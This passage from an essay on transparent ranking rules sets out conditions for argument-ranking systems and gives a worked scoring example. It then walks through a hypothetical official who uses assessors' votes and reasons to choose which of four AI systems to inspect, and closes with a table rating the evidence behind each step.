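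The proposed ranking system must meet seven conditions. The same evidence must always give the same result, and a score may depend only on a small, declared part of that evidence. The system may not consider who wrote an argument or interpret its text. Anyone must be able to reconstruct an old result and trace each part of a score to a public record, and participants must control the settings that apply to them.

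Their own rule ranks an argument by its endorsements plus half the endorsements of the arguments it supports or rebuts. For example, an argument for night buses with 31 endorsements that rebuts one with 9 scores 31 + 4.5 = 35.5. In simulations with artificial voters, the rule's selections covered nearly as many of the available reasons as those of a method that used content labels, with a gap of 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when every submission gave a proper reason, a random selection covered about as many, so this measure hardly distinguishes good selections from poor ones, and the small gap is weak evidence that openness sacrifices little. The rule did beat random selection on other measures, such as how early the reasons appear.

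The comparison with vote counting works best for judgment-based rankings. A recount is the main way to find out whether a count was right, and with five ballots it takes a few minutes. A risk score can also be checked against what defendants later do. Rejecting a well-tested score because its formula is secret might therefore lead to worse decisions, although using it would leave the defendant unable to contest it. Syed and colleagues reply that accuracy cannot make up for that, a value judgment that no experiment can settle.

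Their conditions do not all carry over to advice for officials. The Borda count fails the condition about limited evidence, because adding two harmless systems can change which of the others leads. WeBuildAI gives staff more votes than donors, so who is speaking affects the result. The requirement that anyone can repeat the calculation carries over easily, and an organisation has little excuse for not meeting it when the inputs are votes.

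### One inspection from start to finish

The official who can inspect one of four AI systems could combine several of these designs. Three of her assessors rank the systems A, B, C, D and two rank them B, C, D, A.

She publishes the voting rule before she appoints the assessors. The result will place one system above another only if at least four of the five assessors agree. With four systems, this rule can never produce a loop. Each assessor ranks the systems in a single order, so each must disagree with at least one link in any loop, and a loop would need at least five dissents. But a loop among four systems has at most four links, and the rule allows at most one dissent per link.

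She sets aside a day for each file. Before seeing any votes, she writes down her own choice, which is A because it has the most users. She then sees that all five assessors rank B above C and C above D, but three rank A first and two rank it last. Each assessor has added a short reason, and one of the two who ranked A last writes that its developer has withdrawn it from use. She phones the developer, confirms this and chooses B.

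She recorded the same three things she would have recorded if she had kept to A: her decision (B), the fact that mattered most (the withdrawal), and what would have changed her decision (A still being in use). She did not override anyone, because the panel never named a winner.

If B's developer appeals, a colleague who has seen neither the votes nor her choice reads the four files and writes down an answer before opening the record. Once a year, an outside auditor inspects a few randomly chosen systems from those she passed over. Four such inspections might uncover a serious miss, but even if they find nothing, half of the remaining systems could still be dangerous. The head of the agency can suspend the procedure if a recount fails or if inspections keep finding dangers that every assessor missed.

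In the table, "tested" would mean that a study had measured the step's effect on officials who use a panel's ranking. "Partly tested" means that there is evidence from other people, other advice or simulations. "Untested" means that none of the studies named so far tried the step.

| Step | Who is responsible | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the rule before the votes | official | partly tested: its logic is proven, its effect on her is not |
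| Allow a day for each file | head of agency | partly tested, on AI reviewers |
| Record a choice before seeing the votes | official | partly tested, in experiments with other advice |
| Show agreement, dissent and reasons | staff who count the votes | partly tested, for displays of an AI's confidence |
| Answer the same questions in every case | official | untested |
| Decide appeals without the votes | colleague | untested |
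| Inspect some rejected systems at random | outside auditor | partly tested, in a simulation of benefit payments |
| Suspend the procedure | head of agency | untested |

No step receives the highest rating. An agency could improve on this before using the procedure by testing its officials on old files whose outcomes it knows. It could randomly show some of them a plain ranked list and others the incomplete order with the assessors' reasons, and plant a fact like A's withdrawal in a dissenter's note. Comparing the two groups would show whether seeing the dissent makes officials more likely to telephone.
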